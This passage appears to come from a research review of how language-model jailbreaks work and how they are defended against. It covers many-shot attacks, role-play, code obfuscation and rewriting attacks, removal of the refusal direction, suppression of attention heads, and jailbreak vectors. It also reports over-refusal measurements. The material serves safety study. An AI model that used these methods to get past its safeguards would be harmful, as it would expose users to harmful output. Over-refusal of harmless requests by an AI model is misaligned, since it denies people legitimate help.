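A 20% rise in C makes the attack need six times as many demonstrations, which would be good protection for a model with a short context window. But it only delays the failure, and other attacks can undo it. Anil and colleagues combined demonstrations with a competing-objectives prompt that dictates how the answer begins, and harmful responses became more common at every prompt length they tested. In the invented case, an addition that cut C by 20% would reduce the demonstrations needed from 58 to about 6.

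Halving α squares the number of demonstrations needed, but the resulting prompt of 1.1 million tokens would still fit in the longest context windows. Refusal survives any number of demonstrations only if α falls to zero or K stays above L, so a training method that generalizes across prompt lengths should achieve one of these.

The law is a limited measure of safety because it describes the probability of one particular answer, added up over all its tokens, and a model may be ready to comply using different words. Finding the level at which compliance begins also requires separate tests of what the model writes.

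### Can training flatten the line?

Anil and colleagues measured how the line changed during standard supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Both raised the intercept, so harmful answers became less likely when the prompt contained no demonstrations, but neither reduced the exponent.

The researchers then trained on the attack itself. The supervised data contained prompts with one to ten demonstrations, in every combination of harmful and harmless questions and answers, and each example ended with a harmless answer. They tested the model with up to 30 demonstrations. The intercept rose again, and the exponent barely moved. Reinforcement learning on attacks of up to ten demonstrations, starting from a smaller version of Claude 2.0, had the same result. Changing the share of attack prompts in the training mix, up to half, made no qualitative difference. K did not shift significantly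 in any of this training.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found the opposite. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples, a mix of normal conversations, number-sequence puzzles and many-shot attacks that ended in an appropriate answer. The slope became much flatter, and on three of four test sets it disappeared or changed sign. On the longest prompts they tested, most of which had 48 demonstrations, the share of appropriate responses rose from about 55% to 98% for harmful requests from the same source as the training data. It rose from 71% to 99% and from about 78% to 96% on two other sets of harmful requests, and from under 5% to at least 97% on the insult test.

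The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Anil and colleagues | Ackerman and Panickssery |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 2.0 and a smaller version | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Demonstrations in training | 1 to 10 | 8 to 65 |
| Demonstrations in testing | Up to 30 | Up to 48 |
| Measure | −log P of the whole answer | Log of the average −log P per token |
| Result | Higher intercept, same exponent | Flatter slope |

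The most obvious difference is prompt length. Anil and colleagues tested prompts three times as long as any in training, while Ackerman and Panickssery stayed within the lengths they had trained on, so only Anil and colleagues tested whether refusal generalizes to longer prompts. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Anil and colleagues' line seems to have kept its slope even over the first ten demonstrations, which their training covered.

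Ackerman and Panickssery credit their training data. In half of their attack examples, the made-up conversation used invented speaker labels instead of the model's own markers for user and assistant. They say the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set without such examples. This is plausible, since varied labels should make it harder for a model to learn to resist only one format.

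The training data also differ in what follows the harmful demonstrations. Anil and colleagues included examples where a harmless question came next and got a normal answer. In Ackerman and Panickssery's data, another harmful question and a refusal always followed, so the model could learn to refuse whenever it saw a run of answers to harmful questions. On one test set, additional demonstrations made the harmful answer less likely, as we would expect if the model had learned this. Asking a harmless question after the harmful demonstrations would test this explanation. Ackerman and Panickssery found that over-refusal fell, but they measured it on single questions.

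The difference in measures matters less, because dividing by the length of the answer leaves the exponent unchanged if the answers are of similar length. However, Ackerman and Panickssery fitted a straight line with no floor, so an increase in the floor, K, would look like a flatter slope in their results. A higher floor or a flatter slope would be real protection, but Anil and colleagues found neither.

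Even in Llama, the protection may fail with enough demonstrations. On the test set that shares its source with the training data, the line still sloped downward after fine-tuning, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks would begin at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. They describe this as four times the model's context window, which they give as 8,192 tokens. But in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. By this estimate, refusal could fail in a prompt the model can read, and anyone with the fine-tuned model could test this.

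Anil and colleagues found that models learn ordinary tasks from examples according to power laws similar to those for many-shot attacks, and suspected that training against the attacks might also damage this ability. The Llama experiment makes that worry look less serious. Ackerman and Panickssery's model learned a new task from up to 64 examples just as well after fine-tuning as before. The task was simple, labelling digits as odd or even, but the result shows that a model can resist one kind of pattern in its prompt and still learn from another.

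### Warnings and refusals in the prompt

Developers can also defend against these attacks by adding text to the prompt. Anil and colleagues tested this on Claude 2.0 with attacks of 205 demonstrations, which succeeded 61% of the time without added text. Putting 20 example refusals at the start lowered the rate to 54%. Putting a warning about possible tricks both before and after the attack lowered it to 2%.

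The contrast may be due more to position than to the difference between examples and warnings, because only the warning also appeared at the end. Dai and Patel's results on order also suggest that position matters, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested it directly in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. They added one example refusal to attacks on Llama 3.1 8B that had succeeded 63.5% of the time. The success rate fell to 58.0% when the refusal came at the start, 42.5% when it came in the middle of the demonstrations, and 4.2% when it came after the final request.

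The late refusal does not seem to have made Llama refuse everything, or answer the added example instead of the user. Its over-refusal on XSTest went from 9.0% to 9.2%, and its scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by only 0.3 points. Anil and colleagues did not run such checks on their warning, so its 2% result is harder to interpret.

These results are attack success rates, so they can't directly show whether the added text changes the intercept or the exponent. The warning worked at every length Anil and colleagues tried, from 8 to 205 demonstrations, and the late refusal kept Llama's rate at about 4% or less from 32 to 256 demonstrations. That is encouraging, but a large enough change in the intercept alone would produce the same results over these lengths.

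### Other topics and other labels

Anil and colleagues tested whether demonstrations of harmful answers on some topics would make a model answer harmful requests on another. When the final request was about deception, demonstrations about discrimination alone did not work, but demonstrations from every category except deception worked about as well as demonstrations that included it. In most other categories, leaving out the topic of the final request weakened the attack, but harmful responses still became more common as demonstrations were added.

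Models therefore seem to infer how general a pattern is from how varied the examples are. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, found the same on newer models that read both images and text. They kept the number of demonstrations fixed and varied the number of harm categories covered. With altered text in the demonstrations, going from one category to eight raised the success rate from 26.2% to 41.9% on GPT-5.4 and from 27.5% to 43.7% on Gemini 3.5. They attribute the increase to reduced redundancy, because a second example on the same topic teaches the model little beyond what it learned from the first.

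Kim and colleagues disagree, based on tests of Llama and Qwen models. Sets of examples on many topics had no consistent advantage over sets on one topic, and harmless examples often weakened refusal as much as harmful ones. They conclude that context length matters most. Attack success peaked in quite short prompts, fell, and rose again near the maximum length, a pattern that a single power law can't describe.

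Their main experiments also gave the models a role-play instruction, which makes the results hard to compare with Anil and colleagues'. The instruction may already have given the models a reason to comply, so the examples may have done little besides lengthen the prompt. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted, although attack success still rose near the maximum length. The tests also used only 50 requests. Still, they raise the possibility that some of the effect described by the power law comes from prompt length alone, not from examples of compliance. Anil and colleagues' experiments can't rule this out, because adding demonstrations always makes a prompt longer.

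Kim and colleagues found that harmful examples worked better than harmless ones in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. In the Instruct version, which had undergone safety training, harmful examples were less effective than in the base version and harmless ones were more effective. Kim and colleagues note that Meta reported using supervised fine-tuning to make Llama 3.1 more resistant to many-shot attacks. That training may have protected the model against the known form of the attack but not against long prompts in general, much as GPT-4o resisted optimized strings but not harmful requests rephrased in the past tense.

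The speaker labels matter less than the topics, at least in Claude. Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". On the insult test, these changes shifted the intercept but hardly affected the slope. If anything, they made the attack more effective, perhaps because safety training had not covered those formats.

Anil and colleagues also examined a model's internal states as it read conversations in which the speakers were labeled with unrelated words. They computed the average difference between its states at real user labels and at real assistant labels. Over the first few exchanges, the states at the unrelated labels came to differ in the same direction, so the model was using context to identify which speaker was the user and which was the assistant.

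Llama 3.1 8B seems much worse at this. When Ackerman and Panickssery replaced the standard labels with invented ones, the model gave appropriate responses to 99% or 100% of the harmful requests even before fine-tuning. They suspect it couldn't make sense of the new labels. If so, the model only appeared safe because it didn't understand the prompts, as also happens in languages that models barely understand.

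### Model size

Larger models may be easier to jailbreak with many examples because they learn better from examples. Anil and colleagues compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family and found that larger ones had larger power-law exponents, so each added demonstration had more effect. They expected many-shot attacks to work better as models grew.

Their appendix complicates this. They fitted another law to an older family of models, with up to 52 billion weights, on a test of truthfulness and a set of school mathematics problems:

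−log P = Cₙ(1 + n/n₀)^(−αₙ) + C_N(1 + N/N₀)^(−α_N),

where n is the number of examples and N is the number of weights. Here size lowers the floor, but the exponent for examples, αₙ, is the same for every model. The formula fitted both tasks well and failed on the psychopathy questions. Whether larger models learn faster from examples may therefore depend on the task, and perhaps on the formula that researchers choose to fit.

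The closest newer evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who gave models up to 12 demonstrations. The table shows their success rates when the text in the demonstrations was altered. The last column shows how many times larger the odds of success became, to account for the different starting points.

| Model | No demonstrations | 12 demonstrations | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 37.0% | 71.6% | 4.3 times |
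| Qwen3-VL 4B | 29.6% | 63.1% | 4.1 times |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 21.5% | 61.7% | 5.9 times |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 20.8% | 60.3% | 5.8 times |
| Gemini 3.5 | 19.3% | 50.5% | 4.3 times |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.8% | 46.9% | 7.3 times |

Within the Qwen family, the larger models refused more at every length, but their refusal rates fell somewhat faster as length increased. This roughly matches Anil and colleagues' result, which predicts a better intercept and a worse slope for larger models. The trend is weak, though. The 30B model uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each token, and 12 demonstrations are too few to fit a power law. The demonstrations were also adversarially altered, so the rates are weak evidence of how GPT-5.4 responds to ordinary ones.

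Large models from 2024 and 2025 resist ordinary demonstrations fairly well. Chen and colleagues report that 256 demonstrations succeeded on 10.7% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% of those to DeepSeek-V3, compared with a peak of 63.5% for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures are approximate, because the paper attributes the Llama peak to 32 demonstrations in one place and 64 in another. The much smaller GPT-OSS-20B also resisted up to 128 demonstrations in Dai and Patel's tests, so training must matter as well as size. But the rates for Gemini and DeepSeek were still rising as demonstrations were added, and 256 demonstrations fill only a small part of a million-token context window.

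### Demonstrations as evidence

Zeming Wei and colleagues explained few-shot attacks by treating a model as a mixture of a safe and a harmful way of answering. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) turn a similar idea into a formula that predicts behaviour at each prompt length in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They assume a model has some degree of belief in a latent concept, such as "I am answering as a psychopath". The belief starts at a prior level, and each demonstration that fits the concept adds evidence for it.

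Their formula also covers steering, in which researchers add a multiple of a direction to the model's internal states. With N demonstrations and steering strength m, the log odds of answering in line with the concept are

b + a·m + γN^(1−δ).

Here b is the prior, which is negative for behaviour that the model normally avoids. Steering shifts the prior by a for each unit of strength. The evidence from demonstrations grows with γ, and δ makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. The model is as likely as not to show the behaviour when the whole expression is zero, which happens at

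N* = (−(b + a·m)/γ)^(1/(1−δ)).

Suppose b is −4 and both γ and δ are 0.5. Without steering, the model shows the behaviour 2% of the time with no demonstrations, 7% with 8, 24% with 32, 50% with 64 and 84% with 128. Steering that adds 1 to the log odds lowers the number of demonstrations needed to reach 50% from 64 to 36, and steering that subtracts 1 raises it to 100. Bigelow and colleagues describe such changes as sudden, and they look most abrupt on a logarithmic scale, where 32 and 128 demonstrations are close together.

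They tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The main tests asked yes-or-no questions about five personas, three of them harmful, with up to 128 demonstrations. In Llama, at steering strengths left out of the fitting, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the halfway points. The formula had been fitted to the same personas at other strengths, so the test does not show that it could predict when a new model or a new kind of request will fail.

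The account could explain the training results. Ordinary safety training would lower the prior b but leave γ unchanged, so enough evidence would still overcome the lower prior, while Ackerman and Panickssery's training would have left the demonstrations with almost no effect. But Bigelow and colleagues did not vary the training, and agreeing with a statement about manipulating people is very different from writing instructions for a crime. Nobody has shown that the formula predicts when a model will stop refusing.

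Zhang and colleagues' results offer a rough check on whether later demonstrations should be discounted for requests that a model should refuse. Their Bayesian formula has no discount, so every demonstration adds the same amount to the log odds. But for all seven models in their data with altered text, the first four demonstrations raised the log odds of success more than the next four or the last four did. This favours a discount like Bigelow and colleagues' δ.

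### What the formulas leave open about circuits

A formula that predicts a model's answers does not identify the attention heads and feed-forward layers that produce them. The power law and the Bayesian formula both fit the same kind of data well up to about 128 demonstrations, but they can't both be exactly right, because the Bayesian formula makes −log P fall faster than any power law once the harmful answer is nearly certain. A good fit to either formula is therefore weak evidence about the mechanism.

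Chen and colleagues propose another mechanism, in which reading harmful demonstrations changes the model's computation much as fine-tuning on them would. They recorded the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B at the last token of prompts that all ended with the same harmful request. As the number of demonstrations rose from 1 to 16, the state moved step by step from the region of harmful prompts to the region of harmless ones.

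A gradual build-up of evidence would explain this movement just as well. The movement may also just reflect that the model is about to comply, like Chowdhury and colleagues' scores at the start of the answer. The mathematical argument for fine-tuning is even weaker. Chen and colleagues define the new state as the one a fine-tuning step would produce, which assumes the equivalence they want to prove. Their formula also averages over the demonstrations, so it does not by itself explain why more demonstrations should have a larger effect.

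Anil and colleagues came closer to describing a circuit by analyzing a simplified model of an attention head that averages information from all the demonstrations. As demonstrations are added, the average becomes less noisy and the token at the start of the prompt receives a smaller share of attention. Either change alone produces a power law. But in the basic case, both mechanisms give an exponent of 1 regardless of model size, while the exponents that Anil and colleagues measured in Claude grew with model size. They did not test either mechanism in a real model.

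Bigelow and colleagues intervened inside real models and found that steering usually works in only one or a few layers. This suggests where the belief might be stored, but they leave open how the model computes it from the demonstrations. Finding out would require experiments on individual components, such as activation patching between a prompt with 128 demonstrations and the request alone.

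## Does a model represent the same request in the same way each time?

When a model refuses a plain request but answers it when it is presented differently, it may have failed to recognize the harm, or it may have recognized the harm and answered anyway. Role-play seems to cause the second failure in small open models. Their internal states distinguish harmful from harmless requests strongly at the request, but less so where the answer begins. Studies of other presentations have found both failures. The result depends on the presentation and on the token at which researchers read the model's internal state.

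### One direction for refusal

Much of this research builds on an experiment with 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed the difference between each model's average activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They did this at every layer and at each formatting token between the request and the answer. Each difference gave a candidate direction, and they chose the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests.

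Removing that one direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, for example, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The result held for models trained with and without preference optimization.

These requests were plain, but Llama 2's refusals still depended much less on this direction when the default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, was present. Without a system prompt, removing the direction led the three Llama 2 models to comply with 61.0% to 79.9% of the harmful requests. With the default prompt, the range was 4.4% to 22.6%. The three Qwen models complied with about three-quarters or more of the requests either way. Arditi and colleagues doubt that the wording of the system prompts fully explains the difference between the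 two model families.

It was also unclear what the direction represented, because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones. The difference between the two averages could therefore reflect the harm in the request, the model's upcoming refusal, or both.

### Separating harm from refusal

To separate harmfulness from refusal in a model's internal states, researchers need requests on which the model makes mistakes. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected plain harmful requests that models answered and harmless ones that they refused. They compared the internal states for these requests at the last token of the request and at the last formatting token before the answer.

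Zhao and colleagues found that a model's representations of harmful requests tended to lie close together at the end of the request, whether or not the model refused them. Just before the answer, the harmful requests that the model went on to answer had moved closer to the harmless requests it answered. Harmless requests that it refused had moved closer to the refused harmful ones. The researchers therefore computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction just before the answer. In Llama 2, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

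Adding either direction to a harmless request can make a model refuse it, so refusals alone don't show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore used a task in which recognizing harm and refusing would produce different words. They described a request to the model, asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", and reversing the direction on a harmful request changed it from "Certainly" to "No". Adding the refusal direction to a harmless request generally left the answer at "No".

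The evidence about the harmfulness direction is convincing, because a direction that only produced refusals would not have moved the answer towards "Certainly". The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged, but "No" is both the correct answer for a harmless request and a typical word of refusal. In their conference slides, adding the refusal direction to a harmful request also produced "No", the wrong answer, so the direction may simply make negative words more likely. When a reader of their forum post questioned whether answering "No" counts as refusing, they replied that the direction may indeed work at this shallow level, producing the words that models use to refuse.

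They then examined prompts that had bypassed refusal using persuasion, templates or optimized strings of characters. The refusal signal was generally low, but the harm signal stayed high for some prompts. A classifier based on Qwen2's harm signal identified 75% of the successful persuasion prompts as harmful, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text. So Qwen2 still carried information about the harm in most of these requests, even though it answered them. In the other quarter, either the signal was missing or the classifier failed to detect it.

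### Do jailbroken requests look safe inside the model?

A year earlier, in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each input combines a task with an object, much like "design a bicycle" or "design a bomb", and the combination determines whether the input is unsafe. They then safety-trained the models to give a fixed null output for unsafe inputs.

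For the activation a that an input produces, they calculated

τ = ‖a − μ(unsafe)‖ − ‖a − μ(safe)‖,

where each μ is the average activation for that class. The value is positive when the input lies closer to the safe average. Safety training moved safe and unsafe inputs apart, and successful imitation jailbreaks moved back towards the safe ones. The effect was larger for the kinds of jailbreak that succeeded more often. Jain and colleagues also isolated the change that safety training had made to the weights. This change strongly affected plain unsafe inputs but had almost no effect on jailbroken ones, so the model processed them as if they were safe.

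The two studies conflict less than this suggests, because they measured different token positions. Jain and colleagues used the last input token and the first output tokens, and analysed only attacks that had succeeded. Zhao and colleagues also found that, just before the answer, harmful requests the model was about to answer looked like harmless ones. Because their artificial inputs had no formatting tokens between request and answer, Jain and colleagues couldn't have seen a harm signal that was present at the request but lost before the answer.

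Their models also encountered the distinction between safe and unsafe requests only in safety training, whereas real models are trained on text about crime and injury throughout pretraining. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo*, an exploratory online post, reports that directions taken from late in pretraining can modestly steer the finished chat model, although directions from after pretraining work much better. A chat model's representation of harm may therefore partly predate its refusal training. Jain and colleagues confirmed that plain safe and unsafe requests form separate groups in Llama 2 and Llama 3, but their main evidence about jailbreaks comes from the artificial language.

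### Different presentations, different losses

Different presentations may also affect different signals. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both directions in Llama 3.1 8B for plain harmful requests and for three kinds of successful jailbreak. One framed the request with a persona, another used a second model to rewrite it, and the third hid it in computer code. They also computed directions from the first 32 tokens of the answers. The table describes the results in a late layer of Llama:

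| Presentation | Harm signal at the end of the request | Refusal signal before the answer | Harm signal during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | High | High | High |
| Persona | High | Low | High |
| Semantic rewriting | Below that of harmless requests | High | High |
| Code obfuscation | Close to that of harmless requests | Close to that of harmless requests | Moderate |

This would explain why some studies find that models still recognize harm during a jailbreak and others find that they don't. The persona result is also consistent with the role-play measurements.

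The result for rewriting is harder to explain. If the refusal direction controls refusal, the model should refuse a request that strongly activates it, but all these attacks succeeded. Chua and colleagues computed the direction from plain requests, so it may respond to something else in the rewritten text. Alternatively, later processing may override it. A lower harm signal may also be partly correct, because rewriting often makes a request milder. Chua and colleagues suggest that the rewritten requests resemble educational content.

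The pattern was less clear in Qwen2.5 7B. Requests obfuscated as code again looked harmless, but at one late layer both persona and rewritten requests had moderate to high scores on both directions. Chua and colleagues also state that rewriting made the harm score negative in both models, which is hard to reconcile with the scores they describe for Qwen. The evidence for a contrast between personas and rewriting therefore comes mainly from Llama.

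Chua and colleagues conclude that models recognize harmful content while writing it, even when they had not recognized the request as harmful. This is plausible, since the harmful text is by then in the model's context. But their direction comes from comparing harmful answers with answers to harmless questions, such as one about books on Roman history, so it could partly reflect the topic. It would be better to compare a harmful answer with a harmless one on the same subject, such as a history of explosives that contains no instructions. They also plotted the token where the signal was strongest for each kind of prompt, which makes a return of the signal easier to find.

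### Training the two signals together

If some presentations work by separating the harm signal from the refusal signal, training that ties the two together should make those presentations less effective. Chua and colleagues tested this with a fine-tuning method called HARC, for harmfulness-and-refusal coupling. For a harmful request, the method minimizes

max(0, m − p(harm)) + max(0, m − p(refusal)),

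where each p is the cosine similarity between the model's state and one of the directions, and m is 0.5. If a request scores 0.6 for harm and 0.1 for refusal, the penalty is 0.4, and training pushes the refusal score up. For harmless requests, the method penalizes any positive score. It applies the same penalties during the answer, trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests, and discourages changes to its answers to harmless ones.

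As a control, Chua and colleagues trained the models to write refusals using the same data but without the coupling penalties. They tested both versions with four kinds of attack on JailbreakBench requests, and tested over-refusal on XSTest:

| | Llama: original | Llama: refusal training only | Llama: HARC | Qwen: original | Qwen: refusal training only | Qwen: HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
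| Semantic rewriting | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 15.7% | 14.0% |
| Persuasion | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 27.5% | 4.0% |
| Nested fiction | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Code obfuscation | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 50.5% | 34.0% |
| Average attack success | 43.0% | 15.7% | 9.2% | 63.2% | 25.7% | 13.3% |
| Over-refusal | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 33.9% | 2.6% |

HARC cut the average attack success rate by a factor of about 4.7 in each model, but most of that reduction doesn't require the coupling. Refusal training alone produced about 80% of the drop in Llama and 75% in Qwen. Compared with refusal training alone, HARC cut the attack success rate by a little under half.

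The over-refusal results are better evidence that the link matters. A general increase in refusal would have made the models refuse more harmless requests, as refusal training did, but HARC lowered attack success and over-refusal together. The control lacked the term that preserves answers to harmless requests, which could explain part of the difference. But that term alone should keep over-refusal near its original level, and HARC brought it well below that. After HARC training, rewritten and persona requests also moved inside both models towards the region of plain harmful requests. (The table of attacks doesn't include the persona prompts, so the nearest behavioural test is nested fiction.)

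Code obfuscation gives mixed evidence for Chua and colleagues' explanation that HARC can strengthen a harm signal but can't create one. Consistent with this, HARC lowered the success of code attacks by only 6.0 points in Llama and 7.7 in Qwen. But in Llama, nearly two-thirds of HARC's total advantage over refusal training came from code obfuscation, where their explanation predicts the least benefit. Some of HARC's success must therefore come from something other than connecting an existing harm signal to refusal.

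The formula allows this because it raises the harm and refusal scores separately, without making one depend on the other. Some link seems to have formed anyway, since the two directions became much more similar in the layers that HARC trained. To test whether these particular directions matter, researchers could repeat the training with two unrelated directions while keeping the other terms the same.

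### Attention heads that still respond

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for the parts of the model that lose or keep the signal. They started with about 10,000 attacks on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and kept those that succeeded on a request the model refused in plain form, leaving 378 pairs of plain and attacked requests for Llama 2 and 176 for Llama 3. For each attention head, they measured how much its output at the end of the prompt contributed to the refusal direction.

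About 20 attention heads in each model, mostly in the earliest layers, responded to plain harmful requests but much less to attacks. Another 17 in Llama 3 and 19 in Llama 2, mostly in middle layers, responded more strongly to attacks than to plain requests. Suppressing eight heads from the first group made Llama 3 answer 95.0% of the plain requests it had refused and Llama 2 answer 81.6%. Suppressing about 20 random heads made Llama 3 answer only 4.0% and Llama 2 only 10.2%. Suppressing a few of the heads that respond less to attacks is enough to stop most of these refusals, although Yin and colleagues don't claim that every real attack works this way.

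Yin and colleagues describe the activity that remains as a persistent representation of harmful meaning, but their own analysis gives a reason to doubt this. They split each head's response into a part due to the request and a part due to the wrapper. Both kinds of head responded similarly to the request, but the wrapper lowered the response of the weakened heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised that of the others by about the same amount. The heads that respond more strongly to attacks may therefore be detecting suspicious wrappers. To test this, researchers would have to measure the same heads on harmless requests in those wrappers.

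Some information about the request probably does survive. Yin and colleagues also built a detector from a broader set of components and tested it on WildJailbreak, which includes harmless requests in adversarial wording. With Qwen 7B, the detector scored 0.907 out of a perfect 1, while judging by the model's own refusals scored 0.483. But the detector's success doesn't show that the heads they singled out carry this information. Suppressing those heads lowered activity in later layers by only 14% in Llama 3 and 18% in Llama 2.

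### From the harmful word to the answer

The signal also changes as the model reads. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used pairs of requests that differed mainly in one word, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake. They copied the model's internal state from part of the harmful request into the harmless one and checked whether the model now refused. They mapped this effect across layers and tokens for 40 pairs.

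Copying the state at the harmful word could cause refusal from the early layers on. Copying at the next token had almost no effect in the early layers and its strongest effect in the middle layers, where the model seems to combine the word with the rest of the request. Over the following tokens, the effect weakened and moved into deeper layers, then partly returned at the last token. Reading a direction just before the answer can therefore miss the point where the refusal signal is strongest.

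A string of characters added after a request to attack the model can't change its states at earlier tokens, and neither can the closing instructions in a role-play wrapper. A harm signal that remains at those tokens is therefore not evidence of how well safety training generalizes.

Hu and colleagues used harmful and harmless prompts, none labelled as jailbreaks, to train a detector that uses signals from several layers and tokens. It flagged 98.8% to 100% of the prompts from one kind of natural-language jailbreak in Qwen, Mistral and Llama models. An ordinary linear probe did about as well in Qwen and Llama but caught only 32.0% in Mistral. In Llama, the new detector caught all of the jailbreak prompts when it used the strongest signal from any position, but none when it averaged the signal over all positions.

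That choice may also have inflated the detection rates. A longer prompt gives the detector more positions where it can find a high value, and natural-language jailbreaks are usually long. Hu and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 10% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which are short. Testing the detector on long harmless role-plays would better show whether it detects the request or just the length and style of the prompt.

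*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) tracked the harm signal through the layers at the last token of the prompt. In four model families, the signal rose steadily for harmful prompts and stayed flat or fluctuated for harmless ones. Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute this to models processing surface form in early layers and intent in later ones. But the signal appeared around layer 7 for jailbreaks and around layer 19 for social stereotypes. If they are right about the layers, the early signal for jailbreaks suggests that the model detects the form of a jailbreak before it identifies the user's intent. They didn't intervene on the signal, so their results can't show whether the model uses it.

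### Does the model use the signal?

A detector can work by using information that has no effect on whether the model refuses. Suppose a model stores the topic of every request to choose the right vocabulary. A probe could use the topic to separate requests about weapons from those about cooking, even if the parts of the model that produce refusals don't use it. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) gives a related example, in which a signal identified every harmful prompt under attack, but adding the matching direction couldn't restore refusal without also making the model refuse many harmless prompts.

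Interventions are stronger evidence, but they have limits too. If adding a direction causes refusal, that shows the model can respond to it, though perhaps only at a strength that never occurs naturally. Removing a direction from plain requests tests whether the model relies on it for those requests, but not whether it relies on it when the same request is made in a role-play or in code.

A low score is just as hard to interpret. These studies mostly derive their directions from plain requests, so a model might represent harm in another presentation along a direction they miss. This matters most for code obfuscation, where a model that gives a harmful answer must have worked out much of the hidden request, even though its state looked harmless along both directions. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large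 Language Models* (2026) found that refusal directions vary between kinds of refusal. A probe trained on harmful and harmless requests hidden in the same kind of code could show whether the model encodes the harm in some other way.

Averages can also hide differences between requests. For example, a model that refuses whenever the harm score exceeds 0.5 would refuse all of ten wrapped requests if each scored 0.55. If five scored 1.0 and five scored 0.1, the average would still be 0.55, but the model would refuse only five. When a study reports only the average, readers can't tell whether wrapping weakened the harm signal in every request or removed most of it from some and left the others unchanged. Researchers need each request's score in both presentations and whether the model refused it.

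Researchers could use Zhao and colleagues' question about harm to connect these scores to the model's judgment. They could ask it about harmful role-play requests that the model answers, and about harmless requests in the same role-plays. If the model calls only the harmful requests harmful, and weakening the harmfulness direction changes that judgment, then it is using the signal to judge the request even though the signal doesn't lead it to refuse. If the model calls both kinds harmful, it is probably judging the role-play instead of the request.

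## Do different presentations act through different circuits?

Chua and colleagues found that adding a persona and rewriting the request weaken different internal signals in Llama 3.1 8B. Their measurements don't identify which parts of the model are responsible, or show whether other presentations act on the same parts. One hypothesis is that all successful presentations prevent refusal through the same internal pathway. The alternative is that role-play, code and optimized strings each interfere with refusal through different attention heads and feed-forward layers.

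If role-play and code prompts get past refusal through the same pathway, a correction computed from role-play prompts should also restore refusal when the request is hidden in code. A probe that predicts which role-plays will succeed should also predict which code prompts will. If the pathways are separate, the correction and the probe should both fail outside the presentation they came from.

These tests are less decisive than they seem. Separate pathways can converge, because refusals mostly end in the same few words. A correction applied after that convergence would work on every presentation, even if the earlier pathways differ. A probe can fail on a new presentation because it learned to detect particular wrappers rather than the mechanism.

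### A correction that works on other jailbreaks

The best evidence for sharing comes from Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, a paper published in its final form in 2026. They applied 25 kinds of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests in four open chat models. For each kind that worked well, they took the model's internal state with the wrapper, subtracted its state for the plain request, and averaged the result. This gave one "jailbreak vector" for each kind. They then subtracted a single vector from the model's states while it answered prompts of every kind, using only prompts that had previously succeeded. The table shows how many still succeeded:

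| Model | Random vector | Jailbreak vectors (lowest to highest average) |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66.2% | 0–13.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 56.5% | 0–13.9% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61.3% | 0–0.4% |
| MPT 7B | 71.4% | 0–10.7% |

Each average covers 12 to 14 kinds of jailbreak, only one of which was used to build the vector, so nearly all of the reduction comes from the vector working on other kinds. The vector built from optimized strings, which are unreadable and differ from request to request, stopped every jailbreak in the three models where the researchers tried it. A vector built from a prompt containing a few examples of compliance left 0% to 6.8% of the jailbreaks working.

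The vectors also point in similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. Ball and colleagues take the similarity and the transfer together as signs of a shared component. However, their method could produce both results even if the wrappers had nothing in common. Let a and b be the average states for two kinds of jailbreak, and c the average state for the plain requests. The two vectors are a − c and b − c. If a, b and c have the same length and lie at right angles to one another, then

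cos(a − c, b − c) = (c · c) ÷ (√2‖c‖ × √2‖c‖) = 0.5.

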